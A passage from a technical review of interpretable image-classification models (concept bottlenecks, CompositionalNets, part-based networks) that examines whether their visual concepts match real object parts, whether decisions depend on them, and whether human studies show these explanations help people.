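| CUB birds | 84.54% | 84.80% |
| Aircraft models | 64.03% | 62.95% |
| Skin tumours | 83.18% | 81.39% |
| Average of 11 datasets | 87.38% | 86.97% |

Earlier concept bottlenecks lost more accuracy relative to a linear probe. With an older CLIP backbone, the linear probe averaged 77.01% across three datasets, compared with 76.88% for PCBM-ReD and 68.04% for a 2022 method.

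PCBM-ReD keeps its accuracy because the rebuilt vectors are nearly as useful as the originals. When Gong and colleagues classified images by comparing their vectors with category names, without training on labelled images, accuracy averaged 69.69% with the original vectors and 69.73% with the rebuilt ones. But a good copy of the vectors would be accurate even if the concepts had the wrong names, so these scores are not evidence that the names are right.

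Some models get their accuracy from information that their concepts should not carry. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that classifiers given the true concept labels for each bird reach only about 37% accuracy, while concept bottleneck models typically report more than 70%. The difference must come from something other than the labelled concepts. One possible source is concept leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the answer that is not part of the concept. For example, a score of 0.83 for "long beak" can carry more than whether the beak is long. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, in which such continuous scores raise accuracy but leak more information. A model that seems to lose no accuracy by being interpretable may therefore be less interpretable than it appears.

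*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) restricts the explanation more tightly by requiring its concepts to follow one path down a tree, such as animal, mammal, cat. Each concept vector is the difference between a category and its parent, so the one for "polar bear" represents what distinguishes polar bears from bears in general. The program descends one level at a time and keeps several candidate paths open, because an early mistake would otherwise carry through to every level below. The choice among branches resembles an OR node, but the tree is made of categories rather than object parts. The method recovered the correct concepts more often than the other interpretable methods in the comparison, and its accuracy on full datasets was competitive. However, a faulty tree can produce a wrong explanation.

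Readable concepts have not made these newer models robust. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three concept bottleneck models on images with ten kinds of damage, including noise, fog and masked patches. At the harshest level, average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70–75% to 27–35%, and the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of images. A linear probe on the same features was more accurate than all three models on both clean and damaged images.

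The model that fell furthest uses concepts clustered from image crops, so it is the closest of the three to the visual-concept classifiers. Its concept scores are so nearly equal that tiny changes can reorder them. In one photograph of a cockatoo, randomly deleting pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058, a drop of more than two and a half times the score's usual spread, and the model changed its answer to "American egret". Removing the least stable concepts and retraining the final classifier helped by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet at a moderate level of damage.

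Unlike CompositionalNets, these models do not handle damaged or hidden evidence separately, so a corrupted concept score is added to the sum like any other. This suggests that CompositionalNets are robust because of the occluder model and its supporting losses, and that interpretable concepts alone would not make them robust.

### Occlusion since CompositionalNets

Newer backbones have also made the baseline for part models harder to beat. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found that transformer-based and CNN-based CLIP models were about equally accurate on unobstructed vehicles, but the transformers did much better under scattered obstructions. The paper attributes this to attention, which lets a transformer relate distant parts of an image from its first layers, while a CNN combines them only in its deeper layers, where features from the object and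 the obstruction have already mixed.

Transformers still struggle when little of the object is visible. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) tested DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer, on 196 types of car with up to 90% of the image covered. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than plain grey patches did, so an obstruction interferes with recognition through its appearance as well as by hiding the car. Their program marks regions that look unlike unobstructed cars and paints them grey, then estimates how much of the image is covered and selects a classifier trained for that amount. Over the whole range of occlusion, this raised the average score by 18.5 points over standard training on covered images, and by 23.7 over training on unobstructed ones.

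Gijzen and colleagues consider CompositionalNets limited by their CNN backbones, but the two teams' scores are not directly comparable because they used different images. The program by Gijzen and colleagues still separates the object from whatever covers it, producing a map that a user can inspect. However, it has no dictionary of parts, and an opaque network classifies what remains visible.

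## Do the parts mean what they appear to mean?

Researchers can test whether a visual concept means "wheel" by counting its hits, false alarms and misses on images in which people have marked the wheels. Deng and colleagues showed image patches and worked through one inference, about the corner of a monitor, but reported no such count.

### Visual concepts as part detectors

Wang and colleagues made such a count in 2015. They cropped each photograph to the vehicle and used each visual concept as a detector, which detected a part wherever the feature vector was close enough to the concept. A detection was correct if it fell within 56 pixels of the labelled part. Since loosening the threshold for closeness finds more parts but also produces more false detections, they computed average precision, which summarises the results over all thresholds as a number between 0 and 1.

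PASCAL3D+ marks only a few points per vehicle, so the team had labellers draw boxes around many more parts in about 10,000 images. For each part, they reported the best visual concept and the best single filter. These are the averages for five of the six vehicle types:

| Vehicle | Labelled parts | Best single filter | Best visual concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 35 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplane | 17 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
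| Bicycle | 13 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 12 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 9 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Choosing the best concept or filter by the reported score makes all these figures somewhat too high. This doesn't explain why the concepts scored higher than the filters, though, because there were 512 filters to choose from and only 176 concepts for cars. On the PASCAL3D+ points for cars, a classifier trained with part labels on the same features averaged 0.58, against 0.45 for the best concepts and 0.38 for the best filters. The features therefore contain more information about parts than any one concept captures.

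Two choices made the test easier. The tolerance of 56 pixels is a quarter of the image's shorter side, which is generous for a headlight. The team also defined the parts by their appearance from a particular viewpoint, and a patch can match a label such as "front bumper and ground" more easily than it can match "bumper" from every angle. When they tested each viewpoint separately and kept the best one for each part, the average for cars rose to 0.67, which suggests that many concepts represent a part seen from one direction.

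Choosing the best concept for each part also leaves most of the dictionary untested, because the concepts outnumber the parts by at least four to one. Wang and colleagues therefore tested which parts each concept detected. Many concepts scored poorly on any single part but much better on a group of two to four parts that look alike. One concept responded to both side windows and front windows. Others responded to the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains, and a few had no obvious meaning.

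These results support a weaker reading of the names, in which a visual concept usually stands for an appearance that several parts can share. The centre of a bicycle wheel looks much like the chain ring, for example, so a concept named "wheel hub" could fire on the chain ring and still produce a convincing row of patches.

### Network dissection

Network dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues, automates the comparison with labels and applies it to every unit in a layer. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the main steps:

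1. Run the network on images in which people have labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge the map of positions above the threshold to the size of the image.
4. Compare this region with each labelled region by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.
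5. Match the unit to a concept if the ratio is above 0.04.

The score is the number of different concepts that have at least one matching unit. Ten units that match "wheel" count once.

A ratio of 0.04 is a low threshold. Suppose a unit's region covers 1,000 pixels, the labelled wheels cover 10,000, and they share 500. The ratio is 500 / 10,500, or 0.048, so the unit counts as a wheel detector although half of its region lies outside the wheels and it covers only 5% of them. The test also ignores 99.5% of the unit's responses, some of which may be to plates and headlights.

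Kortylewski and colleagues tested CompositionalNets with network dissection, using only part labels. On three backbones, they compared the units just before the visual-concept layer, the concepts after clustering, and the concepts after further training. Clustering removed matches with parts that vehicles lack, such as "pot" and "cap", and increased the number of units that matched parts such as "door" and "stern". This shows that the dictionary specialises, as one would expect of one built for vehicles, but not how accurately each concept matches its part.

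After further training, fewer units matched each vehicle part. The team suggests that the dictionary had become less repetitive and more diverse. But the number would also fall if some concepts had stopped matching any part, and readers cannot tell from the published bar charts which explanation is right. The team also acknowledges that the labels are coarse. For example, "windowpane" covers the windows of cars, aeroplanes and houses.

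Li and colleagues report that AOGNets got the best dissection score of the networks they compared. Their evidence is one paragraph and one figure on the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. They conclude that the and-or building block has "great potential" to make networks interpretable by design.

The count is weak evidence about the building block. A layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, and the paper mentions no adjustment for width. The three main AOGNets for ImageNet end in 936, 1,440 and 1,400 channels, while the larger ResNets end in 2,048. Width may even have put AOGNets at a disadvantage, but without an adjustment the size of their lead is hard to interpret. AOGNets were also more accurate than most of their rivals, and better features might match more labels regardless of what produced them. A fairer comparison would keep the width, the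 number of weights and the training the same, and change only the wiring.

Even a clear win in that comparison would not show that the nodes act as a grammar. They would do so only if an AND node responded to a whole when its children responded to the parts, and the children of an OR node responded to alternatives, such as the side and front views of a bicycle. Dissecting the last layer does not test either of these conditions.

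### One filter or a pattern across many

Network dissection examines one unit at a time, so it can miss the patterns across channels that Yuille's group studies. Zhu and Zhang's group tried to change the network so that each filter in its top layers would represent one part.

Zhang and colleagues call the result an interpretable CNN. They add a loss to each filter that compares its channel with a set of templates. On a 14 by 14 grid there are 196 positive templates, one centred on each cell, and a negative template for images that do not contain the filter's part. A positive template has the value

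τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

at a distance of d cells from its centre, where τ is a small constant and n is the width of the grid. The value is τ at the centre, drops below zero four cells away and reaches −τ seven cells away. To measure how well a channel fits a template, the program multiplies them cell by cell and adds up the products.

Suppose a filter responds with a strength of 1 to both wheels of a bicycle, eight cells apart. The template centred on the front wheel then gives a fit of τ − τ = 0, the same as if the filter had not responded. If the filter responds only to the front wheel, the fit is τ. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between channels and templates, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. Reducing the loss, which requires no part labels, pushes the filter to respond to one category and to only one place in each image.

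The network also masks each channel. It finds the strongest response, multiplies the channel by the template centred there, and sets negative values to zero. This removes every response more than three cells from the peak.

The main tests used animals from the PASCAL VOC Part dataset. For "part interpretability", the team measured how often a filter's region overlapped its best-matching part by more than 0.2, five times the usual bar in network dissection. They also measured location instability, the same score they used for explanatory graphs. The results for VGG-16 were:

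| Measure | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Part interpretability (higher is better) | 0.495 | 0.770 |
| Location instability (lower is better) | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Accuracy, one animal against other images | 98.66% | 95.39% |
| Accuracy, telling six animals apart | 89.71% | 91.60% |

The result in the first row is partly due to the mask. Zhang and colleagues scored the filters after the mask had removed scattered responses, but the ordinary network had no mask. Applying the same mask to both networks would have shown how much the training itself contributed. Zhang and colleagues also merged the labels into four or five large regions per animal, so a filter for ears and a filter for noses both count as "head".

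Location instability is better evidence, because masking does not move the peak. But the part a filter represents need not have a name. According to *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later version of the work by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it may be a piece of a named part or the joint between two parts.

The loss also restricts what a part can be. A bicycle needs one filter for its front wheel and another for its rear wheel. The 2019 version assumes that no two categories share a part, reasoning that even the eyes of dogs and cats look different in context. Under that assumption, a car's wheel filter should not activate on trucks, whereas an and-or graph can use one wheel node for both. The 2017 paper leaves shared parts to future work.

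The two groups' results are compatible because the evidence for combinations of filters came from networks trained without such a loss. Zhang and colleagues showed that extra training can concentrate a part in one filter, though this reduces accuracy somewhat when the task involves only one category. Anyone inspecting an existing network should therefore look for patterns across channels, while someone training a new one can make the filters easier to read if the task doesn't need shared or repeated parts.

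### Parts shared between categories

*DisParQ* describes a method that keeps patterns across channels and lets categories share them. It uses a frozen DINOv2, which was trained without category labels. The method learns a dictionary of 1,024 concepts, selects at most 16 for each image, and assigns every position to exactly one of them. It also gives each selected concept a code for its appearance in that image, such as the type of wheel. A small decoder then has to rebuild DINOv2's summary of the image from this description alone.

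The description preserves nearly all the information needed for classification. A linear classifier reached 83.2% on ImageNet with the rebuilt summaries and 83.4% with the originals. But removing the appearance codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, so the list of parts and their positions don't fully explain the accuracy. The codes also tend to group by category, so they may leak category information.

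To test whether a concept means the same part in different images, the team used PartImageNet, a collection with outlines of 40 kinds of part. They described each outlined region by the mix of concepts inside it, then ranked the regions in all other images by similarity. A good concept should bring a bird's wing together with other birds' wings. The table gives the share of searches whose first result was the same part, and the mean average precision, which is high only if all the regions showing that part rank near the top:

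| Ranking method | First result correct | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Knows the kind of object, not the part | 43.9% | 44.7% |
| ProtoQuant, a rival dictionary | 79.2% | 22.7% |
| DisParQ concepts | 79.7% | 30.5% |
| DisParQ concepts, then appearance codes | 82.4% | 57.3% |

The first column supports the team's claim that concepts keep their identity across categories, although ProtoQuant does almost as well. In the second column, which measures the whole ranking, the concepts alone do worse than a control based only on the kind of object. On CUB's birds, 36.8% of first results were correct, but the mean average precision was 9.3%, barely above the 7.1% for random order. A concept reliably finds a few close matches, but not every example of a part.

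Some of the shortfall comes from the labels. PartImageNet outlines a head as one part, while DisParQ may divide a close-up into snout, eyes, ears and fur. The team found that the images on which DisParQ did worst relative to other methods were nearly all close-ups of this kind. A person might find the finer division more informative, but it counts as an error in the scoring.

The team's tests of other methods also give a reason not to judge parts by classification accuracy. When they trained ProtoQuant's backbone further with category labels, the accuracy of a linear classifier on its features rose from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct first results in the part search fell from 79.2% to 30.7%.

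In a study, 120 people saw the patches for one concept and a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region that matched the concept or "none of the above". They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, compared with 60% for PIP-Net and about 52% for CFM, two other methods with visual concepts. Picking one of the four regions at random would be right 25% of the time. The patches therefore help people a good deal in predicting where a concept will appear, though people were still wrong almost a third of the time. The correct answer was the region the model had chosen, so the study measured whether people can predict the model's choice, not whether the concept follows a real part.

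The same people rated how consistent each set of patches looked. DisParQ scored highest overall, but on PartImageNet, the most varied of the three collections in the study, all three methods received similarly low ratings.

### Links between parts and wholes

An and-or graph also claims that particular parts make up particular wholes. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested learned links of this kind against human labels. They trained two sparse autoencoders on CLIP. One found 8,192 local features in image patches, and the other found 2,048 global features in the summary of the whole image. A matrix C then predicts each global feature from the local ones:

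global feature i ≈ max(0, Σ C(i, j) · average activity of local feature j + b(i)).

The entries of C cannot be negative, and training drives most of them to zero. In a made-up example, the "bird" feature has weights of 0.6 for wings and 0.5 for beaks, and b is −0.2. If the average activities are 2 for wings and 1 for beaks, the prediction is 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.5. This resembles the sum at an AND node, but there are no OR nodes. Averaging over the image also discards the layout, so a bird and the same parts rearranged could get the same prediction.

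PartImageNet groups its images into 11 broad categories, such as birds, and lists the parts of each. The team picked the global feature that best matched each category and the local feature that best matched each part, which gave 11 × 40 = 440 possible links. They compared the non-zero entries of C with the true list. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the method found:

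| Backbone | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Learned links | 0.897 | 0.889 |
| CLIP | Co-occurrence | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| DINOv2 | Learned links | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| DINOv2 | Co-occurrence | 0.882 | 0.375 |

The co-occurrence method links features that tend to be active in the same images. On CLIP, the learned links were better than the co-occurrence links on both measures. On DINOv2, they included twice as many of the true links, but about a quarter of the learned links were wrong. When the team used each local feature's maximum activity instead of its average, recall on CLIP fell from 0.889 to 0.225.

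The test covers at most 51 of the 10,240 features, chosen using the labels. It also cannot detect when C links a class to its surroundings. Sky often appears behind birds, so C might link a sky feature to "bird", but the test compares only features matched to labelled parts. High precision therefore does not show that C separates parts from surroundings.

Benou and Riklin Raviv also asked 32 people whether highlighted regions were valid parts of a named object. Participants accepted more of the learned links than of the co-occurrence links. However, the study compared only ten links per method. Participants also had instructions to accept a region that covered the whole object, so a "yes" could mean that the two features represented the same thing at two scales.

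Another of their experiments shows that an automatic name can be wrong even when the feature is right. They gave their naming program the exact outlines that people had drawn of the 40 parts, as though each came from a perfect feature, and a vocabulary of 51 names. The program chose the right name for 45% of the parts, compared with 37.5% for an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. In 20% of cases, their program gave the name of the whole object, such as "car" for a side mirror.

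### What would settle the question

Researchers could choose a name for a concept, such as "wheel", using one set of images and test it on another. The second set would need outlines of wheels and of things that resemble them, such as chain rings and dinner plates. Researchers would score every firing of the concept in the model, including weak matches, and report what share of the firings are on wheels and what share of the wheels the concept finds. Running the same test on single filters and random directions, with the same number of candidates and the same outlines, would show how much of the score comes from having many candidates to choose from.

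Labels that nest small parts inside larger ones would allow names at different levels of detail, and dividing a head into smaller parts would no longer count as a mistake.

Testing the links between parts and wholes requires altered images, because ordinary photographs rarely show a part without the things that usually appear with it. Researchers could show the model a bird against a brick wall, the sky without a bird, and a bicycle with its wheels moved above the saddle. A link that means "part of" should still appear when the bird's background changes, but not when the sky is empty. If the model is meant to represent how parts fit together, its score for "bicycle" should also drop when the wheels are moved.

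## Does the decision depend on the parts shown, and does seeing them help people?

Even if a visual concept passes all of these tests and fires only on wheels, the model's answer could depend on something other than the wheels. A person who sees the wheels marked on a photograph might also be unable to tell whether the answer is right. People who call a model "transparent" often mean both that its decisions depend on the parts it displays and that seeing those parts is useful, but these claims need different experiments.

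Wan and colleagues distinguish explanations based on association, which capture correlations, from those based on intervention, which analyse the effects of a deliberate change. In an and-or graph, the total score depends on the wheel node because the program adds that node's score to the total. But a picture of the highest-scoring parts shows only an association between the node and the wheel in the photograph, so someone has to change the image to find out whether the wheel matters.

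### How other information gets into a part's score

A part model has to classify through its part scores, but image content outside the displayed parts can still affect those scores. They come from deep features, whose receptive fields are usually much larger than the patches that researchers display. In the ResNets that many concept models use, the receptive fields cover most or all of the image, according to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The feature vector at a car's front wheel can therefore also carry information about the road, the bonnet and the car's general shape. If this information raises the match with the "wheel" concept, a wheel on a car will score higher than the same wheel leaning against a wall, and the graph will count the difference as evidence from the wheel.

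CompositionalNets may have a related problem if, as Kortylewski and colleagues suggest, some backbones' features barely change when something covers the object. Part of the evidence comes from tests on vehicles that were 60% to 80% hidden. The ResNet-50 version scored 72.9% when the obstructions were pasted into the image and 83.6% when they were real. A version built on VGG-16's fourth pooling layer did better with pasted obstructions (88.1%) than with real ones (76.7%). The team suggests that residual backbones, such as ResNet-50 and ResNeXt, learned from ImageNet photographs to cope with real obstructions, and that this ability transfers less well to pasted ones.

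The evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample of real images was small and a version using VGG-16's last pooling layer also did better on real obstructions. But if the team is right, a feature vector at a covered position can still resemble one for a wheel, and the program may then list a wheel that isn't visible.

Concept leakage can occur even when the concept label is correct. Suppose a model must tell cars from buses using one concept, "has wheels". Both have wheels, so a yes/no answer cannot separate them. But if training pushes the score to about 0.95 for cars and 0.85 for buses, a classifier with a cut-off at 0.9 can. The user sees "has wheels: yes" in both cases and cannot tell that the decision depended on the exact score.

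Converting scores to yes/no values, as Deng and colleagues did, prevents this trick, but a concept can still fire because of the surroundings. Yes/no values can also leak information if every training image of a bird species has the same list of concepts. A network can then recognise the species and output its list, getting every concept right without using the beak or wings in the image.

### The audit of concept bottlenecks

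*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026) investigates why concept bottlenecks are much more accurate than the 37% that the true concept labels support. The team looked for two faults. A model might bypass its concept scores and use information stored elsewhere, or it might use only the scores but base them on the wrong evidence, for example by scoring "curved beak" from the general look of the species.

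To detect a bypass, the team fitted a linear classifier to the displayed concept scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's. They tested an ordinary concept bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which keeps an internal vector for each concept as well as its displayed score. They trained each model once with labels for individual photographs and once with one list of labels per species.

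| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | From displayed scores | From internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |

With labels for each photograph, the scores a user can see account for all but 15.3 points of the concept embedding model's accuracy. Those points depend on information in the model's internal vectors. The gap is much smaller for the ordinary bottleneck, and some of it may come from how the team fitted the comparison classifier.

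A bottleneck without a bypass can still have the other fault. To test for it, the team used BagNet, a type of CNN in which each feature depends on one small square of the image. They shrank the square and measured how well a linear classifier could name the species from the concept scores:

| Backbone | What each feature can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
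| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet | 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet | 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet | 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet's concept scores seems to have come from outside a small patch. The team cautions that changing the backbone may alter more than the receptive field. Small patches also make the concepts less accurate, because 9 by 9 pixels can miss a shape or a pattern.

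When the team trained the 33-pixel version to name the species as well as the concepts, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. CompositionalNets also learn from class labels, but their generative losses help limit this kind of drift.

In the most direct test, the team blurred the part a concept refers to and checked whether the concept's score fell. They also blurred unrelated parts and random patches as controls. The table compares the 33-pixel model, trained only on concepts, with the concept embedding model. Both learned from one list of concepts per species.

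| Model | Fall after blurring the concept's own part | Unrelated part | Random patch | Species answer changed after blurring the concept's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33-pixel model (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| Concept embedding model (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

In the concept embedding model, blurring the wing changed the score of a wing concept hardly more than blurring something unrelated did, yet the model changed its answer almost a fifth of the time. The concept scores would not have shown a user why.

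The 33-pixel model responded to the image, but often to the wrong part. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, whereas blurring other parts lowered the scores of the matching concepts by only 0.135. The strongest responses for head concepts fell close to the head 80% of the time, but those for body concepts fell close to the body only 18% of the time. The head is the best guide to the species, and when all photographs of a species share one list of concepts, it predicts every concept on the list. Training with labels for each photograph narrowed the gap, to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. A small receptive field therefore ensures that the evidence is in the patch, but the patch may show the wrong part.

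These results come from one dataset with noisy labels. The species lists agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so the 37% is a rough reference point rather than a ceiling. The audit also accepts Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage can be useful when a list of concepts is incomplete, provided people know where it occurs. Visual concepts come from clustering, without species lists, so a model using them would not learn to substitute heads for wings in quite the same way. But visual concepts have the same large receptive fields, which had the greatest effect in the audit.

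### The prototype-network test

In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed a similar gap in ProtoPNet and its stored patches, called prototypes. In the original photographs, the network sensibly matched a bird's head to a stored head. They then altered the relevant parts of the photographs by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, a change people could not see. After this, the network matched the stored head to the bird's stomach but still named the correct species.

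This required deliberate interference, but the problem shown in their other experiment could arise by accident. They heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of CUB's 200 species and trained the network on the mixture. At test time, it found strong matches in compressed photographs of these species. When they used the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person, match scores and accuracy both dropped sharply. The network had learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species, but its explanations showed only matching bird parts.

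Training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate. The CUB audit describes several later fixes. Some add a training loss that ties each prototype to a location, and another computes prototypes separately for parts that a segmentation program has outlined. These fixes make a match more likely to come from the displayed patch, but only a restricted receptive field guarantees it.

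### What researchers have tested on part models

For a decision to depend on a visible part, the part has to drive its node and the node has to drive the decision. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, tested the step from node to decision. They used the group's interpretable CNNs, with one part per top-layer filter, and assigned the filters to parts such as a bird's breast or tail. For any single image, the layers above these filters act approximately as a weighted sum:

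score ≈ Σ g(d) · x(d) + b,

where x(d) is the strength of filter d, g(d) is how steeply the score rises with it, and b is a constant. If a head filter has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.0. The program groups images with similar weights, then merges the groups into larger ones. The result is a decision tree that runs from general explanations near the top to one explanation per image at the bottom.

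To check a part's stated contribution, the team removed the activations of its filters and measured how far the network's score fell. For birds, the error at the most general level of the tree averaged 1.3% of the typical score. The stated contributions of individual filters were much less accurate. At the same level, their overlap with the true contributions was only 0.21 for VGG-16, where 1 is a perfect match. The tree is therefore a better guide to how much the network uses "breast" filters as a group than to what any one filter does.

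Removing a filter's activation shows that the network uses the filter, but not that the filter was responding to the breast. The team did not hide parts in the images or test the explanations on people.

Kortylewski and colleagues covered parts of vehicles in images and compared the program's occlusion maps with the true outlines of the obstructions. The maps were generally accurate, so the object model usually fits worse than the occluder model where something covers the vehicle. But the researchers did not report covering a particular part, such as a wheel, and checking that the wheel concepts stopped responding or that the class score changed by the expected amount.

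The and-or interactions that Zhang's group computes describe only the final output and involve no part nodes, so they do not show whether the decision depends on the parts. Accuracy figures for the mined part graphs and the 2017 detector do not show this either, because a model can find heads or bicycles accurately by relying on their surroundings.

### A test that hides the part

The bicycle example shows how one experiment could cover both steps. The side view scored 4.0, including 2.0 for the first wheel and a displacement penalty of 0.5, and the front view scored 2.5. A researcher covers the first wheel and recomputes everything. These are three possible results, again with made-up numbers:

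| First wheel | Second wheel | Frame | Side view | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | The wheel node depended on the wheel, and the other nodes did not |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.4 | Most of the "wheel" score came from the surroundings |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | The other nodes had also used the first wheel |

The graph predicts the result in the top row. The program would then switch to the front view, so the bicycle's overall score should fall by 1.5, from 4.0 to 2.5, rather than by the full 2.0 the wheel had contributed.

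When a model decides by adding up its node scores, the total always agrees with the new scores, so the experiment tests whether the covered part's node stops responding while the others stay the same. For a graph extracted from a network that makes the decisions itself, the total can also be wrong, so the researcher would also compare the change the graph predicts with the change in the network's output.

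The expected result of covering a part depends on the design. In a CompositionalNet, covering a wheel should lower the score at those positions, but no further than the occluder's score. Compositional voting is meant to find a hidden wheel from the parts around it, so the test there should check the concepts whose own patches are covered. In every case, researchers would need to cover equal areas of background and unrelated parts for comparison. They should also try several kinds of covering, because a grey square can disturb the features just by looking unusual.

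### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

Even if a model passed this test, people might not benefit from its explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They compared heat maps from BagNet and from GradCAM, a post-hoc method, with the explanations of two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

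In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The team hid the category names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for CUB's birds, and its last column covers only images the model classified correctly.

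| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. They accepted somewhat fewer with ProtoPNet's matching parts than with the other methods, but GradCAM's heat maps were more useful for picking the right answer. When the model was wrong, that advantage disappeared, and people using GradCAM found the right answer only 26.4% of the time. The team did not run the equivalent test for the prototype models.

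Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings barely tracked the model's scores, with a correlation of 0.06. The participants understood decision trees well enough to answer 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. The team had also simplified the ProtoTree task, asking participants to make only the last two decisions, because the full model's 511 decision nodes had overwhelmed people in pilot studies.

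These were brief studies of people who were not bird experts. They are a reason to be careful about judging an explanation by asking people whether they like it. The same participants said they would give up explanations only if the other model were more accurate, on average by 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

### Concepts as an aid to decisions

Later studies let people change the concepts and see how this affects the prediction. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottlenecks with 12 doctors and trainees who diagnosed skin conditions, and with 104 other people who played blackjack. Participants who could see the concepts agreed with the model more often, but were not significantly more accurate. Five of the 12 medical participants never changed a concept, and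 neither did 29 of the 52 blackjack players who were able to. Changing concepts often increased trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted.

The groups in those studies were small. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran larger studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, in which 363 people sorted emails into genuine and fraudulent, and 342 sorted sparrows into two species. Each model displayed six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. Every participant judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

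| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% | 83% |

Anyone who copied the model every time would have scored 80%, so people who saw the concepts scored only two or three points higher than the model alone. Overall, neither version with concepts was significantly better than showing only the answer. The clearest sign of a benefit was on emails the model had misjudged, where people who saw its concepts got 68% right, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

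People used the controls sensibly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. About a third of the participants with access to the controls changed nothing. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these participants, accuracy with the controls rose to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the answer alone. Some of that difference may reflect how motivated the remaining participants were, although excluding the same kind of participant made no difference in the email study.

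The sparrow study also gave the concepts favourable conditions. The team chose photographs in which all six were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. People had picked and named the concepts in advance. A CompositionalNet has hundreds of unnamed concepts, and a mined part graph has thousands of latent patterns, so users of either would probably find errors harder to spot. Studies of whether people recognise a part, like the one by Benou and Riklin Raviv, do not measure whether people make better decisions.

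### Debugging and correction

People who build part models can reply that these studies measure the wrong use of the parts shown. Unlike a participant who judges ten sparrows, an engineer can repair the model, and one repair can improve many later decisions. Repairing the empty-sky false alarms and correcting single templates in a part graph are both uses of this kind, and a test of whether people can spot a wrong answer would not measure either.

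Results from related models partly support this reply. Furby and colleagues describe earlier work in which people removed misleading concepts from a model after the data had changed. This worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as retraining the model. In a document recommender based on the same idea, users' edits to the concepts improved the accuracy of the recommendations by 20% to 47%.

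But correction works properly only if the score depends on the part it names. If a "curved beak" score reflects the species instead, the classifier has learned to treat it as evidence about the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score then changes the classifier's answer for a reason unrelated to the beak. The CUB audit makes this argument but does not test such corrections.

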